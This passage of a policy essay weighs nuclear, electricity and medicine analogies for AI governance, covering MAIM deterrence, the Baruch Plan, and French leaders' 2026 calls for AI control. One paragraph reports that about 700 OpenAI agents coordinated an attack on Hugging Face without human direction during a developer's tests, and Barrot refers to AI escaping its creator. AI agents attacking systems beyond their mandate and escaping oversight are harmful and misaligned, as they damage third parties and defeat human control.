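They would also have the means, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or insiders could still damage it. If every major power understands this, none has much to gain from seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

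Sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference in a model's training. It could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or power plants. To keep a crisis under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". The paper adds that such deterrence would probably not last, since better chips and algorithms would change what a dangerous project looks like. A long standoff might also encourage countries to build AI that favours its owner and polices rivals, which could make the systems harder to control.

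Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, saying that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge and that they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of escalation. A further weakness of MAIM is that governments may disagree about whether a training run has become a threat. Nuclear deterrence largely avoids this problem because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining such thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

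Even if MAIM works, it gives little support to a French AI programme modelled on the country's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals could easily detect it and would have strong reason to attack it. A middle power that took their argument seriously would spend first on intelligence and cyber operations, and the accounts of Lecornu's August post mention neither. Such a power might also hesitate to concentrate computing at sites such as Fouju, close to Paris, though rivals would have little reason to attack a data centre not used to seek a monopoly.

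Midy's comparison in parliament, which was about an ally withdrawing AI, requires no theory of sabotage.

### The lessons of the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe draw a different lesson from the years 1944 to 1951, when the United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the bomb.

In March 1946 a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US government. The report proposed that a United Nations authority own all the material for nuclear fuel and bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself, because the group thought inspections alone would not be enough. Countries could still run power stations with fuel the authority supplied. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

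Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version in June. Under it, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet counterproposal kept the veto and required countries to destroy their bombs within three months. The United States, the only country with any bombs, could not accept that.

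In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. France had a seat as a permanent member of the Security Council, so it must have been among the ten. It had founded the CEA only 14 months earlier, partly for national defence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. But support for them may be shallow or cynical, as it was by mid-1946, when both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, so its failure does not prove that international control must fail.

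*You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a post from June 2026, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a much weaker body than the plan had proposed, one that applied "partial measures" against the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the superpowers agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI.

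Many researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI", and Hatz finds that most who study the idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to hide and change, and much of it belongs to companies. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Countries have more than 50 years of experience checking nuclear agreements, over a dozen of which require verification. Baker thinks the problems with verifying AI agreements could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods early. This answers much of the technical objection, but the Baruch Plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test its inspections.

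Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without providing a model to copy. It can offer concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The differences between the two cases can also show what will not work. Lecornu's comparison needs a stronger justification than this, because he invokes a French success as a reason to expect another.

### AI as a normal technology

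The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay behind the World Bank slides, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. This comparison allows for large effects, since both technologies transformed society. But they argue that an invention changes an economy only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around it, and that each stage has its own pace. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories.

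Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience. This means preparing to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, without assuming that society can keep a technology out of dangerous hands.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, France should worry less about owning the best model and more about helping schools, companies and public services use good ones. That priority would suit Lecornu's measures better than the comparison with the atom does, as does the comparison with electricity he made in June. The trial of Assistant IA also supports their view, since employees received a capable tool but saved only a few minutes per task.

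*AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay it disputes remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That is a claim about readers' motives and does not refute the essay's argument. The speed of adoption is better evidence against the essay. Many French public employees started using AI without waiting for an official tool, and electricity never spread through offices so quickly.

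A second objection is that AI can do things that electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies could not, such as look for weaknesses in someone else's computer. In July 2026 nearly 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that stronger defences are still the right answer, and resilience would certainly have helped Hugging Face. But the attack came from a developer's own tests, which is a reason to also control how companies test powerful systems.

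The evidence supports electricity as the better guide to how AI will affect offices and public services, where people have to change how they work, and nuclear technology as the better guide to the dangers of the most powerful systems and governments' reasons for restricting them. Lecornu's post makes the more alarming nuclear comparison, but its measures fit the comparison with electricity.

### What the August post leaves out

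Neither Başhoruz's nor Sada El-Balad's account of the post mentions safety, testing or control. Yet nuclear technology also led to safety regulators, international inspections and treaties. Operators must show that a reactor is safe before they start it, report incidents afterwards, and insure against accidents.

These rules made reactors more expensive, but they also helped France deal with faults, such as the 2022 corrosion, before any serious accident. Researchers whose work Hatz reviews want similar rules for AI, including one that would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit.

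Lecornu's silence has a precedent in French history. France developed its nuclear programme first and accepted much of the control later. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 32 years after its first bomb test, and its nuclear safety authority became independent only in 2006, when most of its reactors were at least 20 years old. France benefited greatly from this approach, but it was fortunate to avoid a major accident. It may have less time to correct mistakes with AI.

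The omission may simply reflect the post's purpose of promoting the government's record. Pajot (2024), in *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, describes how talk of geopolitical threats serves to encourage investment in AI. The atom works well for encouraging investment because it suggests both danger and national success. Lecornu used it to call for speed, though it would have supported a call for caution equally well.

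### Barrot and Macron on control

Other French leaders soon made that call. On 27 August, foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told a MEDEF business conference that AI needed a "discipline" of its own. According to KultureGeek, the principles of this discipline are to evaluate models before deployment, monitor them afterwards, report incidents, and share information between states. Barrot referred to the recent incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI, and described a creature that escapes its creator. He insisted he did not want to slow innovation.

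He also named two other risks, according to ABC Color's *Francia apuesta por una tercera vía* (2026): harm to people or democracy, and the bursting of a financial bubble. His example of European success was Airbus, which caught up with Boeing. Airbus is in some ways a better model than the atom for what France wants from AI. Several European countries built it together, it sells to many customers, and regulators must certify its aircraft before they carry passengers.

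France then invited large technology companies to a meeting of the UN Security Council for the first time, on 23 September, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. Two days later, Macron called for an "organisation internationale" in a speech to Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée. Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that the best models must not end up in a few hands that would decide for all humanity, and that rapid advances must not lead people to lose control. The organisation would reconcile technological progress with justice and humanism, according to Cooperativa's *Macron pidió a León XIV crear una organización internacional* (2026). Neither report describes its powers, members or means of enforcing decisions.

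Mélenchon welcomed the idea of a world authority for AI. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed yearly international meetings like those on climate change, and a French agency to test AI systems before they are sold, as is done with medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also takes medicines as his model, according to Libnanews' *IA : Hinton réclame des contrôles avant diffusion*. He wants companies to give an international authority evidence of a model's likely benefits and harms before releasing it. Medicine regulation is a better model for AI products than the IAEA, because medicines also come from many private companies and reach millions of users.

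Macron's proposal is consistent with what he said in June, when the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He wants international control partly because it would give France a say. International rules would also restrict France less than they would the leading countries, because it has fewer advanced models. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the United States and China may well see it much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's.

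Around the time of Macron's speech, about 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluations and a study of a possible international institution. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, favours a body inspired by the IAEA. Laurence's *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?* notes that the United States, China and France did not sign the declaration. It is unclear why France did not, since the declaration was so close to its own position.

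Anne Le Hénanff told the Sénat on 4 November that Washington had blocked a more modest French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026).

Some controls already exist without a new organisation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. France has a national institute for AI evaluation and safety, INESIA, which Le Hénanff intends to use in further work with European partners, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*.

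The United States also remains in an international network of AI evaluation bodies with eight other countries and the EU, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains. The network works on the science of testing and, unlike the IAEA, has no inspectors to send into a laboratory.
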